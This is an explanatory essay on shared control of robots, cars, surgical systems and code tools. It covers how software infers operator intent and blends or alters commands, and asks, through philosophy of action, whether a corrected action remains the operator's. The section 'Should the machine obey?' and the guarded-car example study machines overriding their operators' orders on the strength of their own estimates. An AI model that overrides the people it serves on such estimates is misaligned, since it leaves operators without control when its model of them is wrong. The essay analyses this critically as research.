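# Who authors an action when AI silently corrects a human operator's inputs

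## How a shared-control system changes an operator's command

In shared control, the commands of a person, called the operator, and a machine's own decisions jointly produce what the machine does. The operator may be a surgeon at a robot's console, a driver at the wheel, a gamer with a thumbstick or a programmer at a keyboard. The operator enters a command, software changes it or adds to it, and the machine carries out the result, called the executed action. Engineers usually build machines this way to combine a person's judgment of the situation with movement more precise than a hand can manage.

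Operators often do not know that a system has changed a particular command. A silent correction is a change that the operator is not told about when it happens. It is less clear that the resulting action is the operator's own than it is with a hammer, which adds only its weight to the swing. The answer depends partly on the difference between the command and the operator's intent, meaning what he or she was trying to achieve. If a driver means to stay in lane but steers a little wide, the command does not match the intent. A system that straightens the car departs from the command to serve the intent, but it has only an estimate of what the driver wants.

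### From command to executed action

*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete shared-control system for a robot arm that someone steers from a distance. The operator, working in virtual reality, indicates a position and orientation for the robot's gripper. At the same time, a planning program computes another position and orientation, suited to grasping a nearby object. An arbitration rule sets how much weight each gets and combines the two into one target. A safety filter then searches for joint angles that come as close as possible to that target while keeping the arm a set distance from obstacles. The motors move the arm to those angles, and the operator's next command and the planner's next calculation both start from the new position.

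Operators may learn from feedback that the system has changed their command, but in many systems the feedback is little more than the sight of the robot moving. Some designers provide more. In the experiments for *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), people steering a legged robot had a screen that showed its predicted path. Operators can notice large interventions without such help. Participants who drove a simulated robot by keyboard for *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) remarked that it sometimes took control and overrode their commands. A shift of a few degrees is harder to notice, at least for an operator who has never seen how the same robot responds with the assistance off.

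### The linear blend

The simplest arbitration rule is a weighted average:

executed = α · machine + (1 − α) · human

The arbitration weight α is the machine's share of control. At 0 the operator has full control, and at 1 the machine does. Losey (2024) presents the rule this way in *Shared Autonomy*, a lecture for engineering students.

Suppose the operator steers straight ahead, at 0°, the machine's command points 40° to the left, and the two commands are equally long, so they specify the same speed. With α = 0.25, the robot heads 9.7° to the left, and the blended command is about 4 per cent shorter than either original. With α = 0.5, it heads 20° to the left, and the blended command is about 6 per cent shorter. The blend is shorter because the two commands point in different directions. At α = 0.5, commands in exactly opposite directions cancel out and the robot stops, although neither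 command was to stop.

The legged robot is one example of the weights engineers choose in practice. Its machine share was 0.3 and dropped to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. In the 40° example, that drop would cut the machine's pull from about 12° to about 4°. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), too little autonomy leaves the user with a heavy workload, while too much can erode the user's sense of control. The meaning of α varies between technical papers. In *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues attach it to the human's command, so a high α means more human control.

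A well-known flaw of averaging is that two safe commands can combine into an unsafe one. If the operator steers left around an obstacle and the planner steers right, the average runs straight into it. Guler and colleagues therefore put their safety filter after the blend. In a virtual-reality trial, ten participants rated the filtered system as safer and as interfering less. However, the filter makes it harder to infer authorship from the arbitration weight, α. Even at α = 0, when the blend leaves the operator's command unchanged, the filter can still alter it, so a low α does not guarantee that the robot did what the operator commanded.

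Blending is one of several methods. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 and found input blending in 32. Optimisation, in which software searches for the movement that best satisfies several goals at once, appeared in 41.

### Four machines that alter commands

Aim assist is common in shooting games played with a thumbstick, which is clumsy for pointing. The game's software has the exact position of every opponent. When the player's crosshair passes close to one, the software may slow the crosshair down or draw it toward the target. The player's command is the push on the stick, and the executed action is where the crosshair ends up.

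In robotic surgery on systems such as the da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console and software processes the hand movements before they reach the instruments. Motion scaling shrinks these movements, so at a ratio of 10 to 1, the instrument tip travels one millimetre for every ten the hand travels. Surgeons choose the ratio. *Robot-Assisted Lymph Node-to-Vein Anastomosis*, which draws on 22 operations, recommends 10 to 1 for vessels under half a millimetre wide and 7 to 1 for larger ones. The higher ratio requires broader arm movements.

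Tremor filtering removes the shake of the surgeon's hand from the command. According to *Microsurgery Robots*, a review of the field, a surgeon's tremor measures about 182 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), while microsurgery can require an accuracy of 25 micrometres. Scaling at 10 to 1 would by itself reduce that tremor to about 18 micrometres. A low-pass filter targets the tremor more directly by blocking rapid changes in the command and letting slow ones through. On the NeuroArm, a robot for brain surgery, the surgeon can adjust the frequency at which the blocking begins. The eye-surgery robot in *Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery* sets its thresholds from a recording of the individual surgeon's tremor. The filter works silently, with no message when it removes a twitch, but the surgeon knows that it is on and may have tuned it.

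Virtual fixtures are boundaries or guide paths that exist only in software. A guide path can steer a needle along the line of a suture. A forbidden zone keeps the instrument out of a region, such as the space just in front of the retina. Unlike tremor filters, forbidden zones can block a movement the surgeon made on purpose, which matters for authorship. Surgeons can sometimes feel a limit through the controls. *Soft tissue surgical robot for minimally invasive surgery* explains that the da Vinci's hand controllers can produce resistance to show where the robot arm can and cannot go.

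Lane-keeping assistance uses a camera to follow the lane markings. When the car drifts toward one, an electric motor adds torque to the driver's own at the steering wheel, and the front wheels respond to the sum. Because both torques act on the same mechanism, the driver can usually feel the correction. Manufacturers normally keep the motor weak enough for a determined driver to overpower it, which gives the driver an override, the power to cancel the machine's contribution.

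Code autocomplete uses a language model, a program trained to continue text, to propose the next words or lines based on what a programmer has typed. The suggestion usually appears in grey ahead of the cursor and enters the file only if the programmer accepts it with a keystroke. The programmer can therefore see and reject the machine's contribution before it takes effect, though they may not read what they accept. A surgeon using a tremor filter has no such chance. Phone keyboards that replace mistyped words without asking are more like the tremor filter.

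Two candidate words in a text also can't be averaged. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) describes the same problem for robots that take discrete commands. If the human's command is "up" and the machine's is "right", there is no definite third command between them. Control has to switch between the human and the machine, which is equivalent to a blend in which α is always 0 or 1.

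### From space robots to generative models

Shared control grew out of remote handling, much of it for space. In 1967 the engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which the operator would set goals and a computer routine would carry them out. They intended it for settings where long signal delays or other obstacles ruled out direct steering. Hagenow and colleagues trace the narrower term "shared control" to work in the early 1970s on an "autonomous control subsystem" at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

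Freedy, Hull and colleagues (1971), in *A Computer-Based Learning System for Remote Manipulator Control*, described a subsystem that learned to control a mechanical arm by observing its operator. At first the operator had total control while the computer built up probabilities for what the operator did in each situation. The computer then gradually took over the steering, until the operator was only an "action initiator and inhibitor". By that stage the computer did nearly all of the moving, using what it had learned from the operator's own past choices.

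The terms for these systems have changed over time. Freedy and colleagues used "adaptive aiding", and a 1980 report for the US Navy by Chu, Crooks and Freedy, *Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation*, used "shared man computer control". "Shared autonomy" came into use in the early 1990s with ROTEX, a German space-robot experiment in which software handled local, sensor-guided tasks such as turning a shaft. Selvaggio and colleagues distinguish the two terms, using "shared control" when a person sets the machine's share of control and "shared autonomy" when the system adjusts it. Hagenow and colleagues treat them as interchangeable, as do many engineers.

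*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) brought earlier methods under one framework of prediction and arbitration. It also shifted the emphasis from simply executing the user's input to trying to predict what the user wanted and helping with that. This kind of help remains the dominant purpose. Of the 195 papers in the survey, 111 aimed mainly to improve the quality of the human's input, while 43 aimed to reduce how much input the human had to give. Assistive robots for people with disabilities were the most common application, with 49 papers, and medical robots accounted for 35. The evidence on how people fare with these systems is thinner than the number of papers suggests. Forty-one papers had fewer than two participants, the median among the rest was 10, and most experiments lasted under an hour.

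Generative models have made it harder to say what the operator's unaltered command was. Losey describes a learned model that translates between a joystick with only two directions of movement and a robot arm with many joints. Pushing the stick to the right moves the arm toward a spatula, and once the arm holds the spatula, pushing the stick down produces a stirring motion. Without the model, the push doesn't correspond to any arm movement, so nobody can compare the executed action with an unaltered command. A blend allows that comparison, because setting α to 0 leaves only the operator's command.

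Recent systems can also vary how much control they take during a single task. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026), 20 people used a game controller to retrieve items from a container with a robot arm while a tracker followed their gaze. The software supplied more of the movement as its confidence about which item a person wanted increased, up to full autonomy. Participants provided at least 60 per cent less control input than with two earlier methods, but still reported feeling a high degree of control.

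### Three questions about a corrected action

*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) describes a driver who has been reading while the car steers itself. The driver looks up, wrongly believes that a crash is coming, and jerks the wheel. If the car hands over control as soon as the driver grabs the wheel, the jerk can be catastrophic. A linear blend of the driver's input and the car's own steering is also unsafe. A guard that ignores unsafe inputs lets the car drive on without harm.

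In the blended version, the driver and the software both caused the action, and one can at least try to measure how much each contributed. With the guard in place, the driver's jerk made no difference to the car's path.

The guarded car carried out the driver's intent to avoid a crash by disregarding what the driver did. The blended car swerved partly because of the driver's steering, but the swerve served nobody's purpose. An operator can therefore help cause an action without having their intent carried out, or the reverse. A guard doesn't always serve the operator, however. In a companion case, the software finds no route it rates as safe enough, so the guarded car stays where it is and overrides the driver every time.

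If the swerve injures someone, a court might look at the driver's reading, at the manufacturer's decision to leave out a guard, or at both. Liability, the legal responsibility for harm, does not simply depend on how much each party contributed to it, and a person can be liable without being morally to blame. The name "copilot", popular for AI assistants, implies that the human is responsible. An article in Communications of the ACM explains that in this metaphor the pilot makes the critical decisions, oversees the co-pilot and keeps ultimate responsibility. That fits a grey-text suggestion the user has not yet accepted fairly well, but it is harder to apply to a correction that the pilot never hears about.

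## How the machine infers intent and decides how far to step in

To correct a command so that it serves the operator's intent, a machine needs some estimate of that intent. Most systems infer the goal from the operator's commands, because asking operators to state their goals often works badly. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for this. Many goals lie on a continuum, such as where to put an object down or how large a bite of food to cut, and earlier studies suggest that people and robots work together less well when people have to state their goals.

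### Inferring a goal from commands

The standard method starts with a list of possible goals, such as the objects on a table, and gives each a starting probability. It also needs a model of how a person pursuing each goal would move the controls. After every command, the software multiplies each goal's probability by how likely that command would be if the person had that goal. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

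p(goal | command) ∝ p(command | goal) × p(goal)

Suppose a cup and a bottle on the table are equally likely goals. The operator pushes the stick in a direction that someone who wants the cup would choose with probability 0.8 and someone who wants the bottle would choose with probability 0.4. Multiplying each by the starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.4 and 0.2, so the probability of the cup rises from 0.5 to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A second push of the same kind raises it to 0.80 and a third to 0.89. Each push doubles the odds on the cup, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1.

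The 0.8 and 0.4 come from the model of the person. Engineers often assume a "noisily rational" operator, who usually picks commands that serve the goal well but sometimes slips:

p(command | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the command for that goal)

The number β stands for the operator's reliability. At β = 0, the model treats commands as random, so they carry no information about the goal. As β grows, the model treats them as closer to perfect. If a designer sets β too high for a clumsy operator, one slip of the thumb can greatly change the model's estimate of the goal.

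The estimate of the operator's goal should be updated using only the operator's inputs, not the robot's movement. Javdani and colleagues explain that otherwise the robot would move toward the most likely goal, that movement would be treated as evidence for the goal, and the goal's estimated probability would steadily rise.

Even with that precaution, the software can become overconfident. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, show that the odds grow without limit if the operator keeps giving the same command. In the example, ten pushes toward the cup bring the odds to 1,024:1. If the operator then decides on the bottle, and each push toward it halves the odds, ten more pushes only bring them back to even. Javdani and colleagues don't address this problem because they assume that the goal stays fixed during a task. Aronson and Short suggest gradually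 discounting old evidence by shrinking the logarithm of the odds a little before adding the evidence from each new command. If the software halved the logarithm each time, the probability of the cup could never rise above 0.80, and the software would quickly register a change of mind. Aronson and Short have not yet tested this with users.

### When the goal is missing from the list

Suppose the operator wants a spoon that lies just beyond the cup but isn't on the software's list of goals. Pushes toward the spoon look much like pushes toward the cup, and after ten of them the software gives the cup a probability of 99.9 per cent. The software can't return "none of these", whatever the commands, because the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1. This is true even if the commands fit both listed goals badly. Likelihoods of 0.08 and 0.04 produce the same 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89 as before,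 since only their ratio affects the result.

In *SARI*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey describe what would happen if someone steered a wheelchair-mounted robot arm toward a refrigerator to open it, but the software's known tasks did not include opening the refrigerator. The software would treat the movement as a mistake and guide the arm toward one of its known tasks, however often the user tried again.

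Their alternative learns tasks from the user's own behaviour. The first few times, the user guides the arm to the refrigerator and opens the door with little help. Later, when the commands resemble those earlier occasions, the arm takes over part of the movement. A separate program checks how closely the current behaviour matches the robot's records and returns control to the user if the match is poor. This check adds the missing option that the user is doing none of the known tasks. It presumably works less well for a new task that begins like an old one, because the difference shows up only after the arm has started to help.

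### Acting on an uncertain estimate

After estimating the goal, the machine still has to determine how much of the movement to supply. In Dragan and Srinivasa's policy blending method, the software picks the most likely goal, computes its own movement toward it, and combines that movement with the operator's command through the linear blend. The arbitration weight α depends on a measure of confidence.

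In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa compared two ways of setting α. In the timid mode, α rose with confidence but levelled off before the operator lost control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over once confidence passed a threshold. Eight students used their own arm movements to steer a robot toward the farther of two objects. The software headed for the correct object in some tasks and for whichever object was nearest in others, which at first was the wrong one.

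Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds. The aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower than the timid one overall because of the tasks where the prediction was wrong. When the prediction was correct, every participant was faster in the aggressive mode on hard tasks, and the two modes took about the same time on easy ones. Some participants preferred the timid mode on easy tasks even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. After seeing the robot go wrong, participants did not trust the aggressive mode and could not tell from the robot's movement whether it was heading for the right object.

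Eight people is a small sample, but the experiment's measure of confidence helps explain the result. Confidence was 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. Confidence is therefore high when the arm passes close to the predicted object, even if the operator wants a different one. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes that no single rule for α suits every case, and that α should vary with the situation, the individual user, and how far the robot can rely on its own prediction and on the operator.

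Waiting for confidence can also make help arrive too late. When Javdani and colleagues tested blending on a robot that feeds people, for 69 per cent of the time the software's confidence in the goal was too low for it to help. It took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold, and by then the user had already done the awkward part, turning the fork to point downward.

Their own method helps without settling on one goal. For each possible movement, the software estimates the cost of reaching each goal afterwards, weights those costs by the goals' probabilities, and picks the movement with the lowest expected total. Suppose a distant cup is 30° to the left of straight ahead and an equally distant bottle is 30° to the right. If both are equally likely to be the goal, the sideways pulls cancel and the robot moves straight ahead, which is useful either way. When the probability of the cup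 reaches 0.8, the robot heads about 19° to the left. If the two objects were equally likely and on exactly opposite sides of the hand, the pulls would cancel completely and the robot would add nothing until the operator's commands favoured one of them.

An exact solution would have to account for everything the software might learn later, which takes too much computation. Javdani and colleagues use a shortcut called hindsight optimization, which assumes the true goal will become known at the next moment. As a result, the robot never moves just to find out what the operator wants. They consider this acceptable because the operator keeps giving commands anyway.

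Two experiments compared hindsight optimization with blending. In the first, ten people with robotics experience used joysticks to grasp objects from a table. They finished faster and moved the joystick less with hindsight optimization, but felt less in control and leaned toward preferring blending, though not by a statistically significant margin. One of them disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". In the feeding experiment, with 22 participants in the analysis, people speared their chosen bite more often with hindsight optimization than with blending or direct control, and they preferred it to blending. Their sense of control still fell at each step from direct control to blending, to hindsight optimization, to full autonomy. Preferences may have differed between the experiments because people seem to mind losing control less when the robot takes over a task they find hard.

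Even when the feeding robot correctly estimated the user's goal, it sometimes misjudged the exact position of the bite. Its assistance then kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it.

Some designs limit the operator more, because commands affect the robot only by changing the goal probabilities. Aronson and Short analyse this case for a robot moving through open space toward fixed points. If the robot starts outside the area that its listed goals enclose, it moves into that area whatever the operator does, and the operator can't bring it out again. Once it is inside, the operator can get it to any position, but only by shifting the probabilities until the pulls toward the goals balance there. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control. Javdani and colleagues' robot gives the operator more direct control, since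 it adds the operator's command to its own movement.

### Assistance without a list of goals

Recent systems often replace the list of goals with a generative model trained on recordings of tasks. The model represents which movements are likely in a given situation, so nobody has to specify the goals behind them.

Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, use a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic examples by removing random noise step by step. They add noise to the operator's command and the model removes it, which moves the command toward the kind of movement in the recordings. The amount of noise plays a role similar to α. With a little noise, the result stays close to the command, even if the command was poor. With the maximum amount, the robot does something sensible that has nothing to do with the command. Designers still have to choose the setting.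 According to *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), a control-sharing setting tuned by experiment was a critical component of earlier systems.

In 2026 several groups built assistance on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in words and produce robot movements. In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the user tells the robot what to do and corrects it with a joystick. The robot makes the large movements by itself. When it is about to grasp or release something, it signals on a screen and through the joystick that the user should step in. From then on the software treats the joystick command as a noisy measurement of the movement the user intended:

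p(movement | command) ∝ p(command | movement) × p(movement)

This is Bayes' rule again, applied to movements instead of goals. The last term comes from the pretrained model. Suppose the model gives the highest probability to a heading 40° to the left while the user steers straight ahead. If the two estimates are bell-shaped and equally uncertain, the most likely heading is 20° to the left, the same as in a linear blend with α = 0.5. If the designer treats the joystick as more precise, the result moves toward the user's heading. The two methods give different results when the model assigns high probability to two different movements, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The middle path then has a low probability, so a slight push to the left can select the left-hand path, whereas averaging might steer the robot into the obstacle.

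Seventeen novices used Assistron to rearrange objects on a table. They completed 91.3 per cent of the subtasks, compared with 96.3 per cent with a joystick alone and 13.7 per cent with spoken instructions alone. With Assistron, they had to give input only 56.5 per cent of the time, and they reported less mental and physical effort than with the joystick alone. But they trusted Assistron less and rated it lower on doing what they wanted.

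In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave the pretrained model unchanged and combine its output with the operator's command. They tried a full takeover by the operator, an equal blend, and a rule that sets the blending weight α by how closely the two commands agree. Whenever the operator gave no input, the model had full control. In ten simulated tasks with changed objects or layouts, the model on its own succeeded 15.0 per cent of the time.

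| Control method | Success rate | Share of time with human input |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 15.0% | 0% |
| Equal blend | 92.6% | 10.8% |
| Operator takeover | 93.2% | 11.7% |
| Agreement rule | 97.4% | 30.0% |
| Operator alone | 98.8% | 100% |

A few commands at the right moments were enough to redirect a model that could handle objects well but often went to the wrong place. On a real robot arm, the agreement rule succeeded in 98.3 per cent of trials across three tasks, while the model alone succeeded in 5 to 50 per cent, depending on the task. One person operated the robot throughout each set of tests, so the results are weak evidence of how other people would do. In the simulated tasks, that person used a gamepad for the agreement rule and a keyboard for the other two, which makes the differences between the three rules hard to interpret.

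The agreement rule gives operators almost no control when their commands differ moderately from the machine's, an effect the success rates do not show. The rule sets the machine's share of control at α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands. At 90° each side has half the control, and in direct opposition the operator has nearly all of it. At 40°, however, the machine's share is 99 per cent, and the operator would have to push well past the intended direction to achieve it.

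The problem of the missing goal can also occur with generative models, where it is harder to see because there is no list of goals to check. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user's corrections fall within the range of movements the model would produce. When someone wants a movement outside that range, the model gives it a very low probability and pulls the command toward a more probable one. Song and colleagues suggest detecting such cases and falling back to direct control.

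### Operators who adapt to the assistance

Most of these methods assume that people give the same commands with assistance as without it. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested this assumption with a computer game. Twenty-four people used arrow keys to move a fast, hard-to-control ball and pop bubbles. They played with direct control, with an equal blend of their input and the software's, and with a version in which their keys affected only the software's estimate of which bubble they wanted.

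Players popped more bubbles as assistance increased. Under the equal blend, many steered toward a cluster of bubbles and left the precise movement to the software. In the most automated version, ten players said they pressed keys more or less at random. The recorded key presses supported these accounts, since players changed direction less as assistance increased. Every player tried all three versions, and the order varied between players, so practice is unlikely to explain these differences.

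In a second experiment, the software worked against the operator. Thirty people in a public walkway used a robot arm to pick up cups of candy while the assistance pulled the arm toward three points around the cups rather than the cups themselves. With α at 0.5, participants succeeded in 42 of 120 attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once over the whole session. Some found places where the opposing pulls balanced and let the arm hover there before lowering it. Others first moved the joystick around to see how the arm would respond.

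Success also rose slightly with experience, which Aronson and Short take as a sign that participants adapted to the assistance. This is weaker evidence than the participants' accounts of balancing the arm against the pull, because they had no practice session and may have been learning to use the joystick.

Operators adapt to the robot's behavior, which makes their commands less reliable evidence of their goals. If the robot keeps drifting to the right, an operator who wants to go straight will push left, and the software will treat that push as evidence of a goal on the left. An operator who has learned to rely on the robot may give few commands, and one who is testing the controls gives commands that aim at no goal. A log of commands therefore doesn't show what the operator would have done without assistance. The difference between the command and the executed action can also overstate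 how far the machine departed from the operator's intent, because the operator may have exaggerated the command to get the right result.

### Should the machine obey?

All these systems depart from commands on the assumption that this can serve the operator better. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when this is true. In its model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. The person and the robot receive the same reward. The person knows what the reward depends on but sometimes gives a poor order, while the robot has to learn about the reward from the orders. Researchers call models of this kind assistance games.

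A robot that acts on its best estimate of a person's preferences provably does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, provided its model of the person is correct. Following the order is always among its options, so it does something else only when it expects a better result. The best possible robot follows every order only if the person never makes a mistake, because improving on a mistaken order requires disobeying it.

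Suppose an operator wants a robot to fetch the cup 95 per cent of the time and the bottle the rest, and enters the intended choice 80 per cent of the time. A robot that always follows the command fetches the right object 80 per cent of the time. A robot that uses both figures fetches the cup even when the command is for the bottle, because a mistaken bottle command is more likely (0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19) than an intended one (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04). It is right 95 per cent of the time, but wrong every time the operator wants the bottle. If the 95 per cent figure is mistaken and the operator wants each object equally often, this robot is right only half the time, while one that follows commands is still right 80 per cent of the time.

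Milli and colleagues simulated several kinds of wrong model. The most harmful kind left out something the person cared about. A robot using such a model disobeyed more than it should and could do worse than a fully obedient robot. Adding irrelevant considerations did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still did better than a fully obedient one. Designers should therefore err toward including too many considerations rather than too few.

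How the robot estimated preferences also mattered. It can act on whichever preferences make the person's orders most probable, without assuming in advance which preferences are likely. If the person is noisily rational, a robot using this method follows a first order whenever any other preference-inferring robot would, and misjudging how error-prone the person is doesn't change its actions. Milli and colleagues used the robot's response to first orders to detect gaps in its model. Their robot obeyed the first ten orders while checking how often its model would have led to the same choice after a single order. If the model's choices often differed from the orders, the robot kept obeying. In the simulations, this recovered much of what the robot would otherwise have lost.

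The proofs cover a simplified game in which one round has no effect on the next and preferences never change. Some other assumptions are harder to carry over to real machines. A commercial product also serves its maker, so the reward may not be fully shared. People don't always know what they want before they start. A programmer, for example, may work out a plan while typing. The analysis also treats orders as honest but error-prone signs of preference, whereas the players and candy-seekers in Aronson and Short's experiments chose their commands partly to manage the machine.

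The reward itself may leave out something people care about. Javdani and colleagues' software penalized distance from the target, and in the grasping experiment people reached the target faster with it but felt less in control. Some people may prefer to steer for themselves even if it takes longer. A penalty based on distance ignores that preference, and this kind of omission made Milli and colleagues' simulated robots override people too often.

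## When a movement produced through someone or something else is still one's own action

A machine can give its operator the right result without the result being something the operator did. The robot in the previous section brings the cup no matter which object its operator asks for, because its software has calculated that she nearly always wants the cup. She usually gets what she wanted, but whether she fetched the cup depends on how her intention is connected to the robot's movement. Philosophers have studied such connections for decades, mostly through imaginary cases in which one person's body moves with another person's help.

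### Why the route from intention to movement matters

According to the causal theory of action, the most popular account, a movement is an intentional action if an intention, or a suitable belief and desire, causes it in the right way and supplies the agent's reason for it. When a woman waves to a friend, her intention to greet the friend makes her arm rise and explains why it rose. If a spasm lifted her arm instead, she would not be waving, because no intention would have caused the movement.

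The words "in the right way" are meant to exclude cases like one from Donald Davidson, the theory's founder, which Buckareff (2025) quotes in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, but he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers call this kind of link between mind and movement a deviant causal chain.

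It is hard to say in general terms what is missing here. One common proposal is sensitivity, meaning the movement has to respond to the particular content of the intention. The climber's movement fails this test, because his nerves would have loosened his grip in the same way if he had wanted to let the rope out slowly. Most defenders of the theory also require the intention to keep guiding the movement after starting it.

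Sensitivity already separates some machines from others. A surgeon's tremor filter passes the test because the instrument takes a different path if the surgeon intends one. The cup robot fails because, although the operator gets the cup when she wants it and asks for it, she would also have got the cup if she had wanted the bottle.

Many assistive robots fall in between. The arm may respond well to the operator's choice of object but hardly at all to the path she would like it to take. The causal theory can allow for this, because one event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, gives the example of a man who intentionally flips a switch to light a room and unintentionally turns on the heating. Similarly, an operator may intentionally pick up a cup with a robot arm without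 intentionally moving the arm along the curve it followed.

### The neurophysiologist and the assistant

Sensitivity helps less when a second person completes the movement. In 1979 Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intention from her brain and then stimulates the nerves to her muscles, so that her body moves exactly as she intended. If she had intended to raise the other arm, the neurophysiologist would have raised that one. Peacocke nevertheless denied that the movement is her action, because agents must originate their own actions. He added the condition that the chain from intention to movement "should not run through the intentions of another person".

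John Bishop described a similar case that supports the opposite conclusion. An assistant holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves, and if he let go, her arm would not move. The causal chain runs through his intentional action, but when her arm goes up it is hard to deny that she raised it, because he merely does the job of a missing piece of nerve. Aguilar, in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, therefore considers Peacocke's ban arbitrary. The causal theory lets a chain pass through nerves, wires and even other people's actions, so its defenders need to explain what goes wrong in the neurophysiologist's case in particular.

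Bishop's explanation, published in 1989, is that the neurophysiologist takes over control. Most actions last long enough for the agent to monitor and adjust them, which requires feedback, or information about how the movement is going. In Peacocke's case the information about the patient's arm goes to the neurophysiologist, and he makes the adjustments. In the assistant's case it goes to the patient. Bishop therefore set out conditions for a basic action, one that a person performs directly and not by doing something else:

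- The person intends to do it.
- The intention causes matching behaviour through a mechanism that is sensitive to what the person intends.
- If the mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns to that person's own central mental processes, if it returns to anyone's.

Aguilar argues that these conditions still admit deviant cases, because the neurophysiologist could pass the feedback on to the patient. Bishop lets the assistant bridge the gap from brain to arm, so he has no good reason to rule out someone bridging it from arm to brain. The neurophysiologist and the patient would then both have the feedback, so it would no longer distinguish the two cases.

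In Aguilar's next case, the patient steers by what she sees in mirrors and fake images, and her arm happens to move as she intended. She meets all of Bishop's conditions, although her movement matches her intention only by accident. Bishop could require the feedback to come from the movement itself, but defining that requirement raises similar puzzles about deviant routes, now for the information. Aguilar also points out that Bishop leaves open whether a single intention both starts a movement and monitors it to the end.

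The relay objection matters most for shared control, because many operators depend on relayed feedback. A surgeon at a console sees the instruments through a camera, and motors in the hand controllers produce what she feels. The system that moves the instruments also supplies her information about them. If that information is accurate and she can act on it, the relay doesn't seem to make the operation any less hers.

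A person can also receive good feedback and still lack control, as users of Javdani and colleagues' feeding robot did when it kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot. Bishop's condition therefore needs to require that the operator also be able to change the movement in response to the feedback.

### Whose goal guides the movement

Bishop had another reason for denying that the patient acts. How her body moves is up to the neurophysiologist, even if his general policy is to match her intentions. Buckareff develops this idea in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, in response to an argument about free will by Derk Pereboom.

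In Pereboom's story, neuroscientists press a button just before a man called Plum starts to deliberate. The button makes him reason more selfishly, which ensures that he decides to commit murder. Pereboom holds that Plum acts intentionally but not freely. He argues that there is no important difference between Plum and an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine every decision.

Buckareff replies that Plum doesn't even act intentionally. On his account, an agent must form an intention in response to reasons and then guide the process until the intention is fulfilled. Plum does intend to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists guide the process from there to a result of their choosing. Buckareff sees the same defect in Peacocke's case. The defect would remain even if the button only made the murder more likely, so determinism is not what undermines Plum's agency.

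The second agent's intention doesn't have to match the first agent's exactly. Buckareff imagines a woman who intends to give to Oxfam and a neuroscientist who makes sure that she gives to some famine charity or other. This matters for machines because engineers rarely intend a particular movement. The designers of a lane-keeping system, for example, intend cars to stay in their lanes, whoever is driving.

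Buckareff does not regard all outside help as manipulation. An implant that enables Plum to decide by replacing a damaged pathway in his brain leaves his agency intact, because it has no intentions and works as a part of him. Neuroscientists who had pledged to help Plum achieve his goals, whatever their own goals were, would also leave his agency intact, although they would share responsibility for his decision. Buckareff adds that outside control undermines agency particularly when the person isn't knowingly cooperating.

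The pledge is hard to reconcile with Bishop's remark that even a general policy of matching leaves the neurophysiologist in charge. The difference may be that he can drop a policy whenever he likes, whereas a pledge binds him. Like the pledged helper, corrective software has to follow its rule, though its manufacturer can change the rule in an update.

Pereboom can answer that Plum's mental states and actions show the regular patterns of genuine agency, and that this is enough for Plum to have decided. The dispute matters less for a tremor filter or a lane-keeping motor than for a device that alters how someone deliberates. The filter and the motor intervene after the operator has formed an intention, so their role is closer to the neurophysiologist's than to that of the scientists with the button.

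### Software as a mechanism, an agent or a proxy

If corrective software is only a mechanism, Peacocke's ban does not apply to it, because no second person's intention enters the chain. Whether the action is the operator's then depends on sensitivity and feedback. Lane-keeping usually does well on both, since the driver can feel the motor's torque and overpower it.

A movement made through a mere mechanism isn't always the operator's action, and it may be nobody's. The climber didn't let go of his rope on purpose, and nobody else let go of it. The guarded car in the first section, which didn't respond when its startled driver jerked the wheel, is similar. If its software is only a mechanism, it took the steering away from the driver without anyone else taking over, so nobody was steering at that moment.

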